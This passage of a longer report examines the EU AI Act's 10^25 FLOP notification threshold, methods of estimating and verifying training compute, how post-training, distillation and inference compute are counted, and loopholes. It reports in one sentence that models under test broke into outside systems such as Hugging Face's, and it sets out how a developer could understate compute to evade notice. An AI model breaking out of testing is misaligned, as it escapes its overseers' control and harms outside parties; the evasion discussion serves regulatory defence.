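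Trials on small models reduce the risk, and Anthropic's study shows why they are worth the money. Its team compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. Giving a large model written instructions about what to flag worked best on labelled examples, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team also tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about weapons than the one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues think the labelled examples, which a language model had written, may have been too unlike real documents. They dropped the second check and kept the smaller classifier. A company that had chosen its filter from the scores on those examples would have discovered the mistake only after paying for the full training run.

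## The EU's duty to give notice of a large training run

A company can choose its training data without telling anyone beforehand. If the training run that follows is very large, EU law requires the company to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, around the time pretraining starts, when most of the money for the run is still unspent. The notice costs almost nothing, because the company has to plan its computing anyway, but it includes the size of the run and very little about the model.

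### The threshold and the duties

The duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 51 creates a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale damage. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

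Article 52 requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Under Article 55, the company must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Article 52 doesn't require the company to wait for a reply before it continues training.

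The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company should know it will cross the threshold. Because developers reserve chips before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two-week notice period starts. If it is below, the company must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

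The notice can be short. The Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the company made it, and it allows an error of 30%. A company could therefore forecast 8 × 10^24 FLOP, send no notice, and end up over the threshold at 1.04 × 10^25, with its estimate still within the allowed error. The duty to keep monitoring is meant to catch such cases.

A company can argue in its notice that its model doesn't belong in the class. It has to show, with actual or forecast test results, that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, so a company probably couldn't escape the duties by promising to filter its data.

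The Commission must update the threshold when technical progress makes it obsolete, but it was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The deadline for giving notice was still two weeks on that date, according to its *Article 52* page. The duty began on 2 August 2025. Companies that were already training such a model for the EU market, or planning to, had two weeks from that day to give notice, although the Commission couldn't fine anyone until a year later.

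### When a company knows how large a run will be

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides a model's development into six "knowledge points" to find the best moment to require notice.

| Point | Usual timing | What the company knows | Drawback of giving notice then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of weights, the most computing it could use | Very high uncertainty |
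| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The model's structure, rough number of weights, amount of data, a preliminary plan | Estimates of compute still very uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested structure and tested training settings | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, the training software | Little time for regulators to prepare |
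| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | The company has already committed a great deal |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | The exact total | Too late to prevent anything |

During infrastructure planning, a company knows roughly how many chips it will have. That limits the size of the run but doesn't predict it, because the company may divide the chips among several models or use some to serve customers. A few months later, its engineers have a rough design and an amount of data. They can use these to make a first estimate of the run's size, but they may still change both. They then train small versions of the model to predict how the large one will behave, and a disappointing result can lead them to revise the design.

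The estimate of training compute becomes reliable once the company has fixed the configuration and committed the chips. Erben and colleagues prefer notice at this point because the main spending hasn't started. A notice on day 0 of training could include direct measurements, but the company would already be reluctant to change its plans. By the end of training, the company would know the exact figure but would have already spent the money.

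The study is inconsistent about the timing of this preferred moment. The table puts it between a few days and two weeks before training. The summary says companies would typically be certain one to three weeks before, but recommends notice when they finalise the allocation of computing, "typically 3-4 weeks" before. All three ranges are informed guesses, because developers publish little about their planning and the study relied partly on informal conversations with employees.

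The differences matter because the Act allows up to two weeks for notice after a company becomes certain that its run will require it. A company that is certain four weeks ahead has to give notice at least two weeks before the run. One that becomes certain three days ahead could wait until day 11 of the run, although the Act also requires it to act "without delay". The wait hardly affects a regulator who wants to prepare tests, since training will take months, but it matters much more to one who wants to question the plan before the company starts spending.

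Some companies may also stop training in separate runs and update their models continuously instead, so there would be no single moment when they commit to a run. For that case, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a company commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### What an early notice leaves out

Regulators learn little about the risk from a notice that arrives early enough to prevent anything. Before training, they could still ask for different data, better security or a plan for testing, but they have only an estimate of the computing power to base those requests on. By the time there is a model to test, the company has already paid to train it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend three reports: one when the company commits its resources, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model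 is final.

They would also put more into the first report, including the number and type of chips, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected completion date. The Commission's guidelines don't list any of these as part of a notice, so a company could comply without saying when there will be a model to test. Adding a date would take the company no extra work. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, encourages companies to cooperate informally during training. It may learn these details that way, but only from companies willing to share them.

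The study also mentions asking developers to forecast how a model will perform on certain tests, then comparing the forecasts with the results. A company that forecasts badly doesn't understand its own model very well, and regulators could supervise it more closely. Forecasts would give officials something better than a FLOP count to discuss at the start, though officials couldn't judge them until the test results were in.

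In the earlier formula, a threshold used as an alarm has a false-alarm rate (f) close to 1 for models above it, because every such model triggers the duty, whether or not it is dangerous. This is tolerable only because the alarm leads to testing and reporting, so the loss from a false alarm (K) is small. If crossing 10^25 FLOP forced a company to stop training, K would be extremely large.

### Two ways to measure a run

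A company can estimate its training compute from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% during language model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations.

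Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the run takes about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It passes 10^25 FLOP after 1.25 million seconds, on day 15.

Before the run, the company can't be sure of the 40%. At 20%, the total would still be 2.1 × 10^25, and the run would cross the threshold on day 29. At 60%, the total would be 6.2 × 10^25, and the run would cross on day 10. The company would have to give notice in either case, so even a quite poor forecast can be good enough for a run well above the threshold.

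The other method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To process a token, the model uses each weight in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, for a total of about six per weight for each token. A model with 3 × 10^11 weights trained on 2.3 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 2.3 × 10^13, or about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as in the hardware calculation.

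The formula ignores some operations, especially those that grow with the length of the texts. For Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For models that use only part of their weights for each token, N should include only the weights in use.

The Commission lets companies choose how to estimate training compute. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. However, it can't easily separate two jobs that share the same chips, and it misses computing done on someone else's machines. The formula can attribute operations to each phase of training, which matters if the law counts only some activities, but it uses the sizes of the model and its dataset, which companies may regard as trade secrets.

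### Checking what a company declares

A regulator who asks for both estimates can compare them, and they usually agree to within a factor of two if the company reports honestly. To hide the run in the example while giving the true figures for its chips, a company would have to understate the number of weights or the amount of data. Declaring 2.8 trillion tokens instead of 23 trillion would reduce the formula's result to 5.0 × 10^24, half the threshold. The hardware estimate would still be 4.1 × 10^25, about eight times higher, and the regulator could demand the records behind both figures.

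But a regulator who mechanically followed two of the study's suggestions would let this run go unreported. Erben and colleagues' example of an implausible difference is one of more than tenfold, so the eightfold difference here would pass. They also suggest settling on the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a kind of average that lies closer to the smaller one. Here that is 9.0 × 10^24, just below the threshold. It would be safer to question the company once the estimates differ by about threefold, and to treat the higher estimate as correct until the company explains the lower one.

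A more careful cheat would also understate its chip use, so that both methods gave the same false answer. The regulator would then need outside evidence. Electricity use provides a third estimate of how long the chips ran, and a cloud company that rented them out has billing records. Test scores also help, because a model that performs far better than its declared compute predicts warrants further scrutiny. Employees may report a false declaration, and the Act extends EU whistleblower protection to them.

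None of this is certain to work. According to the study, it is doubtful that the Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies or own the chips itself. Finding an undeclared run is even harder. Erben and colleagues discuss making cloud companies identify their largest customers, mapping large groups of chips, and using satellite images. Most of these measures would need cooperation from other countries.

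The leading companies have little reason to declare a false figure, though, because their best models are so obviously among the most advanced that the Commission could designate them anyway. A company near the threshold would gain more from a false figure, since a slight understatement could let it avoid all the duties.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that need attention. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and greater capability makes misuse and accidents more serious. A developer who reduces compute to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model, so avoiding the rule also tends to reduce the danger. Outsiders can check how much compute was used without learning how the model works. Compute costs money,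 so a threshold spares developers with small budgets.

The strongest of these arguments is that compute can be estimated before a model exists. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but they require a model. The number of users is a good measure of how far a fault would spread, but nobody knows it before release. Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to trigger notice, testing and risk assessment, and the results to determine which safeguards a company must adopt. They accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone if a company can later remove those that prove unnecessary. The EU's rules mostly follow this pattern.

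Heim is also an author of the study for the Joint Research Centre, so the two works' agreement on thresholds is not independent confirmation.

### Raising the threshold to 10^26

A threshold spares small developers only while it stays well above what they can afford. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with about $7 million of training costs, which is a lot for a university but not for a well-funded start-up. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. The study's forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models that would have passed 10^25 FLOP.

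The study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26. The AI Office could then concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The company in the example would no longer have to give notice of its run. To reach 10^26, it would have to run the same chips for about 145 days, or use about 48,000 chips of the same type for 60 days.

A higher threshold would soon need to change again. The study estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, so the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. For this reason, it also recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A regulator who wants to follow the most advanced models should raise the threshold, and the proposal for 10^26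 makes sense only for that aim. A regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger should lower it as algorithms improve.

Much of the disagreement arises because the Act uses the same threshold for the notice, which takes little work, and for several duties that take much more. Requiring too many notices does little harm, but evaluating a model properly takes scarce experts, both at the company and at the AI Office. Lawmakers could keep the notice at 10^25 and move the more demanding duties to 10^26, which would preserve the early warning without requiring a full assessment of every model reported.

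### Objections to the threshold

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to a model's abilities, that nobody has justified the particular thresholds scientifically, and that fixed thresholds will soon be obsolete. Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that the Commission can designate small but capable models individually. That works well for the duties under Article 55 but poorly for early notice, because the Commission would normally have to see what a small model can do before designating it. To keep the threshold from becoming obsolete, they recommend reassessing it continuously. The Act allows this, but as of July 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold.

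According to the study, compute thresholds would become useless if companies could keep the same pretrained model and make it much more capable through cheap later training. The study found no sign of this in 2025. OpenAI's repeated reuse of GPT-4o, described earlier, looks much like it, although later training has not always been cheap.

The Commission's guidelines deal with part of this problem by treating everything a company does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model's life, so the duties under Article 55 continue through each round of improvement. But the Act doesn't seem to require a second notice, so the Commission might get no further warning before later training made the model far more dangerous.

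### What the notices have led to

Little is public about the notices. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but no official list or count of notices seems to be available. There is also no public sign that a notice has led a company to change or postpone a training run. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission wouldn't even say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, although its spokesman stressed that it can restrict or recall them.

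Enforcement has begun by another route, formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first of these on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, had found supervision very cooperative until then. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The more than 30 recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site.

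The article connects the requests with incidents that summer in which models under test broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. A notice of the training run wouldn't have warned anyone of the break-in, since it only has to contain a compute estimate and the method behind it. It doesn't guarantee prompt access to a model either. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026).

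It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that a company never intends to sell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Huxiu article argues that the duties therefore apply only to models released in the EU. For a model headed to market, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the duty begins before release, since they count pretraining as the start of the model's life and call for notice before training is complete. But a company that trains a very large model only for its own research could argue that it doesn't have to give notice.

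## How to count compute spent outside pretraining

The estimate of training compute in a company's notice to the European Commission depends on which work the company counts. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. The recital counts work such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning if the developer intends it to improve the model before deployment. It doesn't mention abandoned training runs, or the training of a second model that helped to teach the first.

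These choices determine whether and when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on generating synthetic text and 8 × 10^24 on pretraining, then runs a round of reinforcement learning every three months, using 1.5 × 10^24 each time. If only pretraining counts, the model never reaches a threshold of 10^25, however much it improves later. If post-training counts too, the model crosses in the second round, about six months after pretraining ended, when customers may already be using it. If the synthetic text also counts, the model crosses when pretraining is about 94% complete. Counting the company's experiments as well could move the date to before pretraining begins.

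A company that has planned all this work has to include it in its forecast, so it would still give notice early. Crossing the compute threshold late is a problem when a company decides to do more reinforcement learning only after seeing how well the first round worked.

### Seven principles

In 2025 the researchers Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed seven principles for this kind of accounting:

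1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on the project.
2. Leave out what other people spent on resources that were already openly available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risk.
4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

Counting compute across the whole project makes it harder to hide work by moving it elsewhere. Casper and colleagues define a developer broadly enough to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so a company couldn't keep some of its training out of the count by having a partner do it.

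They were responding partly to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, whose *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends a narrower count. That count leaves out discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include what they learned, and recomputation, which means repeating a calculation to avoid storing the result in memory. If a product combines models that were never trained together, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, the developer counts each one separately. A developer with several variants of one pretrained model reports only the best one in each six-month period.

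Casper and colleagues object that the narrower rules would let developers strategically omit large parts of their work. A company could train ten candidate models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, keep the best, and report a tenth of the compute it used. The Forum has a good case for excluding recomputation, since repeating a calculation doesn't improve the model. Its case for excluding discarded versions is weaker, because engineers learn from a failed version what to avoid in the next one.

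But counting the whole project's compute can also give a misleading measure of a model's danger. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked at a leading company could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The two companies might then have equally dangerous models, though only the leading company's crosses the threshold. It is also unclear how to divide an experiment's compute among five later models that benefited from it. The broad count is better for finding organisations able to build dangerous models than for ranking the models themselves.

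Without the exemption, a company just under a threshold would have an incentive to skip extra safety work to stay under it. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* is easy to classify as safety work because it had no other purpose. Reinforcement learning that makes a chatbot both more polite and more useful is much harder to classify, and a company would be tempted to call it safety work.

Itemised reports are the best protection against companies leaving out compute, because a regulator can see what is missing and add it back, which a single total doesn't allow. The regulator could also use them to recalculate old figures if the accounting standard changed.

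Small research teams already publish such accounts. *It's All Training* (2026), about models trained on synthetic text, reports 16,044 GPU-hours, nearly all of the project's computing (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Producing the final body of text took 6,145 GPU-hours, and exploratory development took the rest. Split by type of work, the same total includes 10,804 GPU-hours for generating text and 4,936 for training. It omits the computing behind the team's calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for training the team's helper models.

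*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 GPU-hours by stage and states that this figure excludes tests, retries, discarded runs and experimental branches. A regulator would therefore know to ask about these, but might be unable to check the answers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the jurisdictions with compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

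### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Casper and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how much a narrow count can omit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training the model V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, with 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training.

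DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. During post-training, V3 learned to reason partly from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and the 5,000 hours also exclude the training of those models.

Leaving out the teacher lowers V3's total only slightly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. Together these come to about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price, which would add 5% to V3's total. V3 may have learned from an earlier version of R1, so this is a rough guide to what its teacher cost.

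The missing research computing is probably much larger, but neither paper gives a figure for it. If final runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at Denain and Wu's three companies (10% to 23%), V3's $5.6 million was part of a total of roughly $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries.

Whether research compute is counted could decide whether the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, the hours reported for V3 and R1 together come to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. If research used twice that much compute, including it would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The same models would therefore put DeepSeek below the threshold by the Forum's method and probably above it by the method of Casper and colleagues.

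### The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, so it hardly mattered how a regulator counted the rest. The article describes how this changed with reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

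The paper's main example is OpenAI's o1, which the writers believe OpenAI built from GPT-4o using less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions in a mathematics test. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. The writers judged that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

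They also cited R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from about 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. They estimated that this training took a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model. By DeepSeek's own figures, it took about 4% as many GPU-hours, which suggests the gain required even less compute than they estimated.

In 2025, compute for reasoning training through reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Some expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Its growth has to slow once it uses as much compute as pretraining, because further growth then requires a larger total compute budget.

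The usual totals also left out other uses of compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, and rules typically counted only the student's training. Generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of that model's pretraining budget. The EU's AI Act counts such work, but the 2023 US executive order, which required reports above 10^26 operations, did not. Rules also left out reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Training and running them can take a lot of compute, since a company may need to generate millions of answers.

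None of the leading companies seems to have published its own compute split for 2026. The most useful public measurement is in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which studies the energy used to build language models. In the full pipeline it measured, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the compute excluding offline data generation. That share is within the range Ball and Ramakrishnan reported for all post-training in mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive".

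Experiments on small models suggest that the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning should rise with the total budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share is about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

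The share of compute spent outside pretraining can be much higher when a developer starts from somebody else's model. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 with failed attempts, against 327 for the other training stages combined. Those figures exclude the original model's pretraining. If Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, is right, Cursor spent more compute on post-training its model Composer 1.5 than the original developer had spent on pretraining.

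Pretraining may also grow again at the leading companies. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed the pretraining problems that had long kept it on GPT-4o. A rule that assumed a fixed ratio between pretraining and later training would therefore soon be wrong.

### Thomson 1, item by item

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters published an unusually complete account of how it further trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the EU's hardware method to report the compute for this model and for a smaller one built from Qwen3.6-35B.

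| Stage | Chips and days, large model | Utilisation | Large model, FLOP | Small model, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 for 11.8 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 | 8.33 × 10^22 |
| Preference training, stage 1 | 64 for 0.3 | 66% | 2.13 × 10^21 | 6.76 × 10^20 |
| Preference training, stage 2 | 64 for 0.4 | 66% | 3.25 × 10^21 | none |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 for 2.7 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 | 3.19 × 10^22 |
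| Models judging the attempts, stage 1 | 32 for 2.7 | 35% | 5.80 × 10^21 | 1.06 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 for 5.7 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 | 3.08 × 10^22 |
| Models judging the attempts, stage 2 | 32 for 5.7 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 | 5.59 × 10^21 |
| Total | 87,842 GPU-hours | | 4.60 × 10^23 | 1.63 × 10^23 |

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. The small model's total corresponds to 35,207 GPU-hours.

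For the large model, reinforcement learning and its judges took 44% of the operations but 57% of the GPU-hours, because the chips did less useful work per hour at that stage. A rule that counted only the continued pretraining would miss nearly half the operations. The judges alone accounted for almost 6%, and writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind said regulators overlook this sort of item.

The total is given to three digits, but it is less certain than that. The utilisation figures come from measurements on the small model, and the figure for the second stage of reinforcement learning has a margin of 19 percentage points either way. The 85% figure for continued pretraining is unusually high. The total would be 2.1 × 10^23 if utilisation had been 30% throughout, and 7.1 × 10^23 if it had been 100%. The report gives the formula for the EU's other method as a cross-check but does not give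 a result from it.

All three totals are far below 10^25, and the company concludes that neither model triggers the EU's stricter duties. But the company doesn't count the compute used to train Qwen itself, and neither would Casper and colleagues, since Qwen was already openly available. Including it might not change the outcome, because the large Qwen model uses 17 billion weights for each token. By the formula 6 × N × D, its developer would have needed about 98 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

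There is also no line for synthetic data or for experiments. The company estimates that the final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000, while development as a whole cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and outside partners. Most of that went into research and infrastructure that it can reuse. This is a good argument for separate thresholds for cost and compute, since the project looks tiny by compute alone.

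The compute raised the average score on the company's own selection of tests from 73.0 for Qwen to 78.5 for Thomson. Even less compute was enough to change the model's safety. Before the main training, the company adjusted Qwen's values to make an intermediate version called Snowdon, using 210 GPU-hours and 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.005% of the EU threshold. Snowdon's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Later training brought the safety score back up to 93.4. No plausible compute threshold would be low enough to cover a modification like Snowdon, so only testing the modified model would reveal the change in safety.

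### Four legal loopholes

Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that make a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute that counts under the law. They compare the EU AI Act with California's vetoed SB 1047 and the US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

| Technique | Effect on compute | Treatment in the EU's Act | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
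| Fine-tuning an existing model | Spreads training over several runs | Probably counts | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute (proposed for the US) |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less | Not addressed | Cover the student if the teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with new weights | Saves 20% to 76% | Probably counts the total but ignores the saving | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
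| Using more compute for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer replaces about 100 times as much training | Doesn't count | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

The US order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 would have counted it only when the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could therefore have started with a model just below that threshold and fine-tuned it well past that point.

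A developer could also evade the threshold deliberately by training a teacher model above it, keeping that model in-house, and selling only a student model that falls below it. Regulators could close this gap by covering every student of a large teacher, provided they knew about the teacher. This rule would be difficult to apply to a company that had copied a rival's model through the rival's public service, because the rival may never have disclosed its training compute.

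The 15% rule is meant to exempt the many people who fine-tune models with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from the relationship between pretraining compute and a model's prediction errors. In that relationship, 14.4% more compute reduces errors by about 2%, which they take as the smallest improvement that can be reliably detected. But reasoning training improves a model much more per operation than pretraining does. The step from GPT-4o to o1 probably took less than 10% extra compute and R1-Zero took about 4%, so both would have fallen below the threshold. The rule would work better as a minimum for reporting, combined with a duty to repeat the tests whenever a model's abilities increase sharply.

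Counting the compute behind each answer is harder still. Suppose a model was trained with 10^24 operations and would normally use about 10^11 per request. If the developer used 10^14 instead, a thousandfold increase, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train. (These figures correct an error in the exponents of their example.) In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. But customers can often choose how much compute a model uses per answer, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

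Pistillo and Villalobos concede that developers may find the method too expensive to use widely, because they pay for the extra computing with every answer. That expense is less reassuring now. A 2026 Epoch AI article argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly, and that extra computing at the time of use often looks more efficient than more reinforcement learning for tasks the model can solve at all. A high cost per answer also matters less to someone looking for one serious software flaw, who doesn't need millions of answers.

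### Capability gained without further training

Even a perfect count of training compute would miss what people add to a finished model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that these additions weaken any safety policy that relies mainly on pre-release tests. They describe three sources of extra capability.

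One kind of compute used outside pretraining is inference, the computing a model does to answer a request. With a new method of combining many attempts, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Using more compute at inference narrows the gap between closed models, which companies can control, and open models, which they can't.

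The system around a model, including its tools, instructions and other models working with it, can also make it more capable. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. Such a system can be cheap compared with pretraining, and others can copy the design once they know it.

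The third source is a restricted asset that the developer's testers don't have, such as classified data on software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens or specialised military hardware. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of this effect is hard to estimate because outsiders can't test it. Few people hold such assets, but many of these people work for governments.

In the earlier formula, all this lowers q, the chance that a check catches a dangerous model. A test may be accurate for the tools available when it is run but outdated a few months later, even if the weights haven't changed.

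Goemans and colleagues argue that developers should keep testing models, but should measure what a particular kind of attacker could get out of a model with a given budget and amount of time, because the model's absolute limit is becoming too hard to find. Governments could help with tests that use restricted assets. After release, developers should watch for new techniques and retest the model when one appears. They could also forecast future gains, which seems most feasible for inference because gains there follow fairly regular trends.

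They also propose rules for parties other than the model's developer. A company whose coding agent is much more capable than its underlying model would share responsibility for testing. Rules for whole organisations, like those Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, could require an internal review before a model is given much more time to think. Agents could carry identifiers and work within set limits. Cloud companies could look for suspicious combinations of content and heavy computing, if they can do so lawfully and without exposing customers' data. Finally, society can prepare for misuse that these measures fail to prevent, for instance by having DNA synthesis firms screen orders.

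Critics could answer that the underlying model still matters most. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so controlling those models would control the systems too. Goemans and colleagues accept that the best models set the upper limit, but argue that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level without needing the best one. This is persuasive for dangers that require a fixed level of capability, such as breaking into a poorly defended hospital network, but less so for attacks that only the best systems can manage.

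The other objection is that the alternatives are premature or won't work. Organisational rules can turn into box-ticking, the companies building on models are too numerous to supervise, and monitoring cloud customers raises serious legal problems. Goemans and colleagues concede most of this and say only that preparation should begin before testing has clearly failed. They don't measure how much inference or tools add to dangerous abilities specifically, but they call for research on it. Without such measurements, it is hard to say how much money should move from testing models to the alternatives.

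The law has barely begun to account for compute spent outside pretraining. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of their compute thresholds attaches a duty to inference. The comparison omits California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers. The survey also reviewed 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen have some commercial technology, but it is mostly built on the assumption that the company cooperates and the attacker has modest skill. None would be adequate against a capable state running its own models.

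The gap in the EU's rules is narrower than Ansari's finding may suggest, because a developer's duties for a systemic-risk model continue after release. But a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP can become much more capable in use without its developer taking on those duties, unless the Commission designates the model individually.

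## Anthropic's delays before training and before internal use

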